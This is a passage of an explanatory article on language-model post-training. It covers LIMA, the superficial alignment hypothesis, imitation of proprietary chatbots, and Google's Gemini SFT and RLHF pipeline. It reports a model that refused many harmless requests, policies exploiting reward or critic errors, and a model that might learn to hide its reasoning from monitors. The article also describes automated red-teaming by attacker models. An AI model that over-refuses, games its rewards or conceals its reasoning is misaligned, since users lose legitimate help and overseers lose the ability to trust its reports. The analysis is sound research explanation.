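The team built Alpaca 65B by following an earlier recipe, fine-tuning LIMA's base model on 52,000 model-written demonstrations. LIMA beat it with about a fiftieth of the examples. DaVinci003 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF.

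Zhou and colleagues emphasize that LIMA's answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, but more than half of those cases were ties, and GPT-4 won three times as often as it lost. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could also be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large about one time in 13 if each prompt received one judgment. That lead was wider, 54% to 23%, when GPT-4 judged the answers.

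A bigger problem is that only Alpaca shared LIMA's base model. DaVinci003 differed in its pre-training as well as its post-training, and the team didn't train LLaMA 65B with RLHF for comparison. The results show that a thousand good examples can turn a strong base model into an assistant that people like about as much as one RLHF product of the time, but not what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. Of 50 answers the team graded, 25 were excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failed. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

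### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, the team fine-tuned a 7B version of LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored 3.83, and the one trained on unfiltered data from the same site scored 3.33. The model trained on wikiHow articles, which were well written but all answered "how to" questions, scored 3.49. Zhou and colleagues take its lower score than the filtered Stack Exchange model's as evidence that varied prompts help, though the two websites differ in other ways too. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples didn't improve the score.

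Adding a few examples of a missing kind helped much more. The original LIMA was trained on no conversations of more than one turn, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when the team tested it on some. After the team added 30 such conversations and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. This large gain from so few examples suggests that the base model could already hold a conversation. It also means that the original thousand examples had not brought out everything the model could do.

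Later experiments support the emphasis on variety. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. When every training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right, the models kept using those words even when later instructed to use numbers. Giving the moves random names in each training example largely fixed this.

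The evidence on quantity is more mixed. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba base model, on worked math solutions. With the same number of updates, the model scored 61.7% on a competition math test after eight passes over 2,500 solutions, and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. It scored 66.0% after eight passes over the full 20,000, in larger batches. Repetition therefore mattered more than new examples, but new examples still helped. Quality also had a large effect. Training on poor math solutions cut the model's score on a coding test from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on solutions with full reasoning and checked answers raised it to 55.1%.

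### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training teaches it which style or format to use with people. In the French example, the model learned the capital in pre-training, and post-training makes it answer "Paris" instead of continuing the quiz sheet.

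The terms "knowledge", "ability" and "style" are vague, but the hypothesis still makes testable predictions. A good prompt should get similar answers from a base model without fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate a stronger chatbot should pick up its manner more easily than its accuracy. Performance on a task should level off after a small number of training examples.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found support for the first prediction. They took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and checked, at each token, what the base model would have chosen after the same text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences involved words such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember", and were concentrated near the start of an answer.

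These figures understate the change, because a single early word can determine whether an answer is helpful or a refusal. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token about 45 times, even though it was always continuing text that the chat model had begun.

Lin and colleagues then tried a more direct test. They gave base models a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of a polished assistant. OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

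| Base model | With the prompt | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Each row holds the base model fixed, unlike LIMA's comparison with DaVinci003. Without the sample answers and instructions, Llama 2 70B scored 3.33, so the prompt closed the whole gap. But the sample answers deliberately copied features of ChatGPT's style, which may have raised the scores from the OpenAI graders. The prompted models also remained weak at coding and math, and Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for such tasks.

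### Copying a stronger chatbot

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, many developers fine-tuned open models on its answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online.

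Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The style was close. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model.

Accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13B base model scored 20, the imitation model 15 and ChatGPT 31. Training on more conversations brought little improvement on any of the benchmarks, while using a larger base model helped consistently. Training on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised the 13B model's Natural Questions score to 27. Part of that gain may come from format, because the test requires an exact match and so favors brief answers.

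These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, since style transferred easily but general knowledge did not. However, they weaken LIMA's evidence for it. If crowd workers overlook errors in confident, well-organized answers, their preferences can't show that a model trained on a thousand examples is as capable as its rivals.

### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite answers instead. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%.

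They also varied the number of task examples, up to 10,000 or more for some tasks. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number grew. In math, coding and multistep questions, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

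Its defenders can reply that the extra examples were drawing out an ability the base model already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

C(task, score | model) = length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model

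The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with access to a base model, but would need a very long one without it. The program includes any prompts, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, so the measure puts prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale.

To keep programs short, the team used the model itself to compress the training examples. An example's compressed size is its SFT loss in different units, so an example close to what the model would have written anyway adds very little to the program's length.

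Before adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Gaining the last few points took much longer programs. SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference.

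Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. But the post-trained SmolLM3 did far better than any program they found for the base model. A better program may exist, because their search can only find upper limits on the length of the shortest program. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems. Because they set no cutoff for a "short" program or a "high" score, their version of the hypothesis is a matter of degree.

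Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions, and compared what the probes could detect with what the models answered. The probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. The probes also distinguished true statements from false ones, including negated statements, almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered poorly on this task too, but post-training corrected them.

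In both cases, the information was present before post-training, which mainly changed how the model used it to answer. Laubrock finds this largely consistent with the hypothesis, but the changes weren't confined to the network's last layers and could make a judgment much better or much worse. In the two models with published checkpoints from each stage, the change in authorship judgments came during SFT.

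The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Base models already contain most of what a good assistant needs, and a few examples can set its style, but they are not enough for every skill.

### Do demonstrations teach a model to guess?

If knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, a demonstration can require a fact that the model doesn't have. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this danger in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. The Decoder reports that he described two kinds of false statement, one of which occurs when a model completes a pattern without expressing its uncertainty. Goldberg (2023) sets out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

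If the demonstrations contain 100 factual questions and the model knows the answers to 60, SFT still trains it to answer all 100 confidently. It may memorize the other 40 answers, which does little harm. Or it may learn a more general habit of giving a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one, and that habit will carry over to new questions.

Demonstrations from a stronger chatbot make this worse. They contain facts the smaller model may not have learned, and training on them may also lead it to decline questions it could have answered.

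A reward can treat the cases differently. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that is right with probability p then earns an average of p − c(1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, guessing is always worthwhile. With c = 4, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

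Goldberg notes that training can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so developers may need to demonstrate it first. He also notes that a badly chosen penalty can make the model decline to answer too often. The argument also assumes that the reward depends on whether the answer is true. A reward model trained on people's preferences may instead reward confident errors, like those the crowd workers missed in the imitation study.

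In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about SFT by fine-tuning PaLM 2, a Google model that preceded Gemini, on factual questions. They varied the share of questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. This supports the main part of the argument, though the test used short factual questions, not the mixed demonstrations that produce a chatbot.

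A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's SFT model made up less information than its RLHF model. But that result came from tasks where the facts are in the prompt, whereas Goldberg's argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory. The small gain in truthfulness that OpenAI's raters found is only weak support for using rewards on those questions.

The best defense of SFT is that developers can match the demonstrations to what the model knows. They can ask the base model each question several times and compare its answers with the correct one. If the model is never right, they can drop the question or make "I don't know" the target answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unfamiliar facts greatly reduced the harm without lowering accuracy, and that stopping training early also helped.

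Developers who match demonstrations to a base model would have to repeat the check for every new model, because each has learned different things. Demonstrations would therefore go out of date much as preference data does.

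## How Google trains Gemini with both methods

Google explains Gemini's post-training to the public in a few short paragraphs, last updated in July 2024. SFT trains the model on "carefully selected examples of excellent answers". RLHF then uses scores from a reward model trained on people's ratings of answers relative to one another. Google published far more detail about the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, including a comparison of SFT alone with SFT plus RLHF. It has since described several changes to the rewards but disclosed little about how it trained its newest models.

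### Teaching a child and training a model

Google compares SFT to teaching children to write by showing them well-written stories and essays. As in SFT, the child sees only good work and gets no comments on their own writing. But a child can learn a general lesson about plot from a story and forget the wording, whereas SFT trains the model to predict the wording token by token. A closer comparison would be a child who covers an essay with a sheet of paper and works through it one word at a time, guessing each word before uncovering it.

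Preference data trains the reward model, which then scores answers that no person has seen. Google also compares preference data to rewarding a child for a job well done, but Gemini's rewards come from the reward model. Training therefore pushes Gemini toward answers that fit the reward model's estimate of what people prefer, including any mistakes in that estimate.

A child can look forward to a reward and work for it, whereas the score in RLHF is a number that sets how far, and in which direction, training changes the model's parameters. Developers usually subtract an average from the score, so a decent answer can become less likely if the model's other answers to the same prompt scored higher. The standard therefore rises as the model improves, rather than staying fixed as "a job well done" suggests.

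Google's third comparison is with students who learn from their teachers' comments. A comment identifies what is wrong with an essay, but a reward model returns only a score, so reinforcement learning needs many attempts to find which features earn a high score.

Google notes that preference data sometimes includes offensive or incorrect answers so that models learn to recognize and avoid them. Developers can't use such answers as targets in SFT, because training on them would make the model more likely to produce them, but a reward model needs bad answers to learn to score them low.

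Google also states that training favors the "most widely preferred" responses. If Google reduces ratings to a winner and a loser, as most developers do, the data records how many people preferred an answer but not how strongly. An answer that most raters slightly prefer can then outscore one that a minority strongly prefers.

### The four stages

Google made two kinds of chat model from the first Gemini base models, one for its own app and one for outside developers. It described a four-stage post-training process for both.

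Google first collected prompts, each a single message or a whole conversation. It bought some from vendors, licensed others and generated the rest. The demonstrations, ratings and reinforcement learning all used prompts from this collection, so a kind of request missing from it could be missing from every later stage.

The second stage was SFT. Experts wrote some of the target answers. Models generated others, and people revised or reviewed some of these. The team used software and simple rules to keep the examples varied across abilities, uses and topics.

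Some instructions, such as a word limit, are easy for a program to check. For these, the team generated answers with a model and edited them to comply, using automatic checks to help make examples for the model to imitate. In later Gemini models, automatic checks also supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

To train the developers' models in languages other than English, the team translated many of its English demonstrations. It filtered out prompts that don't translate well, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter or for a word with one E, two As and one U. At least three people judged each translated pair, and the team kept it if most of them found it accurate. For the app, the team also adapted content to local cultures, so "president of the United States" became "prime minister of Japan" in Japanese.

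In the third stage, raters compared candidate answers and commented on individual ones, judging qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. Google used the results to train its reward models. Google says it collected ratings as well as demonstrations because, for many abilities, people find it easier to say which answer is better than to write an ideal one.

Google found that the value of the ratings depended heavily on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing a good answer with obvious nonsense adds almost nothing, because the correction from one comparison is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. If two answers have equal scores, p is 0.5. If the winner was already 4 points ahead, p is 0.98, and the correction is about 28 times smaller.

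In the fourth stage, RLHF, Google trained the policy against the reward models and reported further gains over SFT alone.

### How ratings repair the reward model

Google runs RLHF as a cycle. Reinforcement learning trains Gemini to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Google then evaluates the results, collects more ratings, and improves the reward model for the next round of training.

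The French question shows why the cycle helps. Suppose that after SFT the model answers "Paris." 59.4% of the time, "The capital of France is Paris." 39.6% of the time and with a rambling paragraph about the city 1% of the time. Raters have hardly ever seen a rambling paragraph, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 3, compared with 1 and 2 for the other answers. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities by e², e⁴ and e⁶ and rescales them:

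| | "Paris." | Full sentence | Rambling paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1% |
| RLHF with the faulty score of 3 | 15% | 72% | 13% |
| RLHF after the score falls to 0 | 17% | 83% | 0.04% |

In the middle row, raters see about 13 rambling answers in every 100, instead of one. They mark these as worse, and the retrained reward model gives them a lower score. If Google then repeats reinforcement learning from the SFT model, the rambling paragraph almost disappears.

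The Pong player that never scored, in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, came from training without this cycle.

The cycle is better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. Training pushes the policy toward answers with inflated scores, so raters soon see them. If the reward model scores a good answer too low, the policy gives that answer less often, and raters may never get the chance to correct the score. Developers can reduce this problem by including answers from earlier or different models among the candidates. This may be one reason Google's sampling strategy mattered so much. Google hasn't published the strategy or how many rounds it ran.

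The July 2024 version of the app also used scoring after training. According to Google, Gemini drafted several versions of each response, a safety check removed any that broke its guidelines, and the app ranked the rest by quality and showed the best.

Ranking drafts can have much the same effect as reinforcement learning. If a model gives the full sentence about Paris 40% of the time, and software picks the best of three drafts, users see the full sentence 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The model hasn't changed, but each answer takes three times as much computation to generate. Google doesn't state whether the ranking used the same reward model as training.

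### What each stage added

Google tested two versions of the app's Gemini Pro model on questions about images, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and RLHF. Raters compared the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Google converted each rating to a number from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero meant no preference. The average rating favored the version trained with both methods by 0.223 ± 0.06.

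The lead is nearly four times the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is harder to judge because it reflects both how often raters preferred the RLHF version and how strongly. If every rater had expressed the strongest possible preference, the RLHF version would have won about 57% of the comparisons. With preferences half as strong, it would have won about 65%. Google used the same scale to compare coding answers, where Gemini Pro led the older, PaLM 2-based version of Bard by 0.19 and Gemini Ultra led Gemini Pro by 0.13. The prompts differed, but RLHF apparently improved image answers about as much as a new generation of model improved coding answers.

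This result agrees with InstructGPT's win rate over its SFT model and has the same limitation, because the second stage also used extra data and computation. Google didn't report what the SFT-only version would have scored with more demonstrations. The comparison also relied on raters' preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy, so it doesn't show whether the RLHF version read images more accurately.

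Google did test the effect of SFT on accuracy. It took Gemini Ultra before and after the SFT stage for the developers' image model and ran both on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Infographic VQA (infographics) | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 76.6% | 79.5% |
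| VQAv2 (everyday images) | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The base model could already do most of this. Google thinks the gains most likely came from following instructions better, which made the answers match the style of the reference answers. That explanation fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Demonstrations had a larger effect when they taught the model to do something new. Google trained an early version of the developers' Gemini Pro to use tools by writing short pieces of code. Software runs the code and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning on examples of tool use:

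| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| MATH (competition math) | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Realtime QA (current events) | 39.2% | 70.8% |

Much of the gain came from the tools themselves, since fine-tuning on old text can't teach a model this week's news. But a model must call a tool in the right format to use it, and demonstrations can teach the model that format directly.

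Google's other results from this period are weaker evidence of what the two methods do. For instance, on prompts with several requirements, Gemini Ultra met 87.4% of the individual requirements and a post-trained PaLM 2 met 59.5%, but the two models also had different pre-training.

### Examples and preferences for safety

Google used both methods to make the first Gemini models safer. It listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, unfounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behavior, and collected prompts likely to produce them. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of these prompts after watching models fail. Language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated attacks on the models supplied the rest.

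The team then needed good answers to problematic prompts. People wrote some, and the model produced others through a procedure loosely based on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers under written principles. Google put versions of its content policies in the prompt, and the model revised its draft to comply and chose between several candidates. The resulting answers became demonstrations. Google varied the policy text by subject, so for a question about an election, it instructed the model to stay neutral.

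In this procedure, the examples reflect a judgment about quality made before SFT begins, whereas a reward model scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

For RLHF, the team collected safety-focused comparisons and added them to the general reward model's training data, so one score had to reflect both safety and helpfulness. Google called balancing the two a critical challenge, noting that a bare refusal is harmless but useless to the person asking.

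A reward model's scores depend on whose ratings it was trained on, as one of Google's examples shows. A user asked for help with a credible-looking website claiming that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard wrote the page, describing a disc surrounded by a wall of ice. Gemini declined, recommended reliable scientific sources and gave advice for a page that was clearly satire. Google labeled Gemini's answer "safer and more helpful". The user might have agreed that it was safer but not that it was more helpful, so a reward model trained on users' ratings could score the two answers differently from one trained on Google's.

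SFT on text-only safety examples was ineffective at preventing harmful answers when a dangerous request combined text with images. Google therefore built separate sets of safety examples with images, and later reported notable improvements in tests on image prompts.

LIMA had a similar gap with multi-turn conversations, and adding 30 examples of them largely closed it. In both cases, the demonstrations had less effect on a kind of input they didn't include. Google's finding covers only SFT, and Google didn't report whether text-only safety preferences would have carried over to images any better in RLHF.

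### Critics, automatic checks and more reinforcement learning

Google kept the sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning for its 2025 models but changed where the rewards came from. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the post-training data as similar to that of Gemini 1.5, two generations earlier. The data consisted of carefully vetted pairs of instructions and answers, human preferences, and examples of tool use. Google also used Gemini itself more to check data quality at each stage.

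The safety training of Gemini 2.5 used what Google calls reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, or RL*F. The reward combined two signals.

The first came from a reward model like the one in the four-stage process, and the second from a critic, a language model prompted to grade answers against a written rubric.

The critic needs no preference data. To penalize lecturing, for example, the team can add a line to the rubric and test the new version on stored answers before using it in training. With only a reward model, the team would have to collect comparisons in which one answer lectures and the other doesn't, and then retrain.

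A rubric contains only what somebody thought to write down, so it can miss qualities that people prefer but can't explain. A critic can also misapply its rubric, and a policy trained on its grades may learn to exploit the errors. Using both the critic and the reward model gives some protection, because an answer then has to score well on two measures with different weaknesses. The amount of protection depends on how each is weighted, which Google hasn't published. If the reward model counts for far more than the critic, an appealing answer that breaks a rule can still score higher than one that follows it.

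Outside safety, *Gemini 2.5* reports a shift toward verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as a test that code must pass. Google also used "model-based generative rewards", which usually come from a model that writes an assessment. Neither kind requires a person to compare answers, so Google could train on longer and more complicated tasks, including some that involve several steps and tool use.

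Google used more computing power for reinforcement learning and changed the algorithm to keep long training runs stable, but it gave no figures and didn't name the algorithm. It also used reinforcement learning to train the models to "think", or generate a long stretch of reasoning before answering. Google released its first experimental thinking model in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 extended thinking to all kinds of tasks.

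Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. On LMArena's scale, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula with different units, a 122-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 111 points over its predecessor. Google credits the gains to better data, more computing power for reinforcement learning and improved algorithms. The base models had also improved, and Google didn't publish results that separate these causes.

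Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and the models smaller than it by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's probabilities for the next token. To save storage, Google kept only a limited number of those probabilities at each position. Like SFT, distillation trains a model to imitate, but it provides more information at each position because it gives probabilities for several possible tokens instead of a single token. If the larger model had already been through reinforcement learning, distillation could pass some of the effect on to the smaller one.

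### The cost of refusing too often

The table shows how safety violations and helpfulness changed as Google rebalanced the training for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Each figure is the change from a Gemini 1.5 model of the same class, as measured by automatic tests.

| | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Policy violations, images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
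| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the text policies less often than its predecessor but refused many harmless requests, so Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less. Gemini 2.5 was much more helpful than Gemini 1.5, but 2.5 Pro lost most of the improvement in text safety. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or minor violations, often in creative writing such as historical fiction.

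Both SFT and RL*F contributed to the change. During SFT, the team revised refusals where a helpful and permissible answer existed, and during RL*F, it rewarded helpfulness alongside compliance. *Gemini 2.5* doesn't report results for either stage alone, so nobody outside Google can tell which one caused the excessive refusals in Gemini 2.0 or which one fixed them.

A second test gave a different result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was slightly more helpful than its predecessor. Google had Gemini models act as attackers that tried to provoke unsafe or unhelpful answers, and automatic judges rewarded the attackers when they succeeded. Unhelpful answers made up 9.5% of the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 8.1% for 2.0 Flash and 6.6% for 2.5 Flash. The attackers probably looked for different failures from those in the fixed test.

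These attacks can produce thousands of informative examples an hour, which Google uses to build new training sets and tests. They extend the cycle of finding and repairing faults by using a second set of models to search for the policy's weaknesses, whereas ordinary RLHF exposes the reward model's weaknesses by accident as the policy is trained to score higher.

### What Google discloses about Gemini 3 and 4

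Google still used both methods for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short public summary of the model, lists SFT and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback among the safety measures. It divides the post-training data into instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. The description of Gemini 2.5 did not list reinforcement learning data as a category.

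Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning could draw on problems in multistep reasoning and theorem proving. These problems suit verifiable rewards, because a program can check a formal proof line by line. But the model card doesn't describe how Google calculated the rewards.

The training data also included conversations with users and text generated by AI. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a European disclosure document for the Gemini 3 Pro family, adds that Google generated data with Gemini 3 models and may also have used fine-tuned internal ones. The summary doesn't separate pre-training data from post-training data, so Google could have used the generated text as demonstrations, general training text or both.

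Companies report the amount of training text on the form in only three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Even a large set of demonstrations would be too small to notice in a total of more than 10 trillion. A million demonstrations of 500 tokens each would come to 500 million tokens, or 0.005% of 10 trillion.

Google has said even less about the updates to Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports much better benchmark results than Gemini 3 Pro's but does not explain what training produced the improvement. For the training data, it refers readers to the earlier card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) mentions "algorithmic improvements" to the model's reasoning, and its entry on training data names only the preceding model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

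The most recent generation began with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, much longer than the earlier model cards, but its section on model training takes up less than two pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the methods described there as data filtering, monitoring during pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning, and calls them standard. He attributes the lack of detail to trade secrets.

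Mowshowitz also quotes Google's policy on the monitors it uses to check Argon's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Google avoids including them in the rewards, because training the model directly against them might teach it to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better.

Google hasn't published how many demonstrations or comparisons it used for any of these Gemini models. It hasn't named the reinforcement learning algorithm or given the strength of any KL penalty. It published results from before and after each stage for image answers in the first generation, but hasn't done so for Gemini 3 and 4. OpenAI published nearly all of this for InstructGPT in 2022, and the Allen Institute still does for its Olmo models.

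The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that tracks what AI companies disclose, includes Google's security argument for withholding details about the data: detailed reporting would help attackers poison the data or extract private information. This is plausible for a list of sources, since an attacker who knew which websites or vendors Google relied on could try to plant text there. It is a weaker reason for withholding the number of comparisons or the score of an SFT-only model, because those figures would be of little use to an attacker, though quite useful to a competitor.

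Google's Gemma models offer some indirect evidence, because anyone can download and examine them. Google lists the same three categories of post-training data for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3: instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human preferences. The two families probably share much of their approach, but Gemma models are smaller, and the shared categories don't show that Google used the same amounts of each, the same rewards or the same order of training. More direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on a Gemini model that had been through only the SFT stage.

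## A controlled comparison: unfamiliar prompts and variety of answers

OpenAI and Google mainly measured which answers people preferred. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, also tested how well each method works on unfamiliar prompts and how much the answers vary. They compared SFT and RLHF with best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model generates N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N uses the same reward model as RLHF but leaves the SFT model unchanged, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

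### Models and test prompts

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B as the base model. For summarization, the team trained an SFT model on the Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, and a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons from the same source. They then ran PPO from the SFT model with a KL weight β of 0.05. For instruction following, they used the AlpacaFarm models, which another group had released. That group trained its SFT model to imitate answers from an OpenAI model, and people compared the SFT model's answers to supply the preference data. Best-of-N used 16 drafts.

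| Task | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | New Reddit posts | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail |
| Instruction following | New instructions of the same kind as in training | AlpacaEval, a mixture from several public datasets |
| | | Sequential Instructions, which ask for several related steps |

One sequential instruction asks the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belongs there.

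GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer. In a small check, its judgments matched those of human labelers 69% to 74% of the time, about as often as labelers agree with one another on such summaries.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

In summarization, best-of-16 did better than RLHF, and RLHF did better than SFT, on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. People also agree less about news summaries, so the reward model may have lost little real accuracy. That would explain why best-of-16 still worked on news.

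In instruction following, RLHF performed best and SFT worst on every test set. On AlpacaEval, the three methods' win rates against the reference answers fell by about the same amount. On the sequential instructions, RLHF's win rate fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is one reason RLHF works well in chatbots, whose users make requests unlike those in training.

RLHF's advantage in summarizing news is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4's judgment. When the team checked that judgment on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference summary 24% of the time and the SFT summary to the reference 8% of the time. Human labelers preferred each to the reference 30% of the time, but 25 articles are too few to show that the methods are equal.

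### Two kinds of variety

A model can give nearly the same answer every time it receives a particular prompt, or it can write in much the same way whatever the prompt. To measure both, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For a score D that rates how varied a set of texts is:

variety within prompts = average over prompts of D(the 16 answers to that prompt)

variety across prompts = D(one answer from each of the 500 prompts)

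They used three versions of D. The first measures variety in wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. The second measures variety in meaning. A small model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors, so identical answers score 0. The third measures logical disagreement. It rises when sentences from different answers contradict each other and falls when one implies the other.

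The team published exact figures for OPT, an older family of Meta models. These are for the 6.7-billion-parameter version:

| | SFT, within prompts | RLHF, within prompts | SFT, across prompts | RLHF, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

RLHF removed 91% of the SFT model's variety in wording and 87% of its variety in meaning among answers to the same prompt, but none of its variety among answers to different prompts. When the RLHF model summarized the same post repeatedly, it wrote almost the same summary each time. Smaller OPT models did lose some variety across prompts. At 125 million parameters, the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

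LLaMA's summaries for the same prompt also became much less varied in wording and meaning, but not in logic. Its summaries across different prompts became slightly less varied. Best-of-16 didn't reduce variety across prompts in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that loss. In instruction following, the team found no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

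### Why rewards narrow the answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use a measure of variety that is easy to calculate for the French question. It starts from the probability that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

collision probability = sum over answers of π(y | x)²

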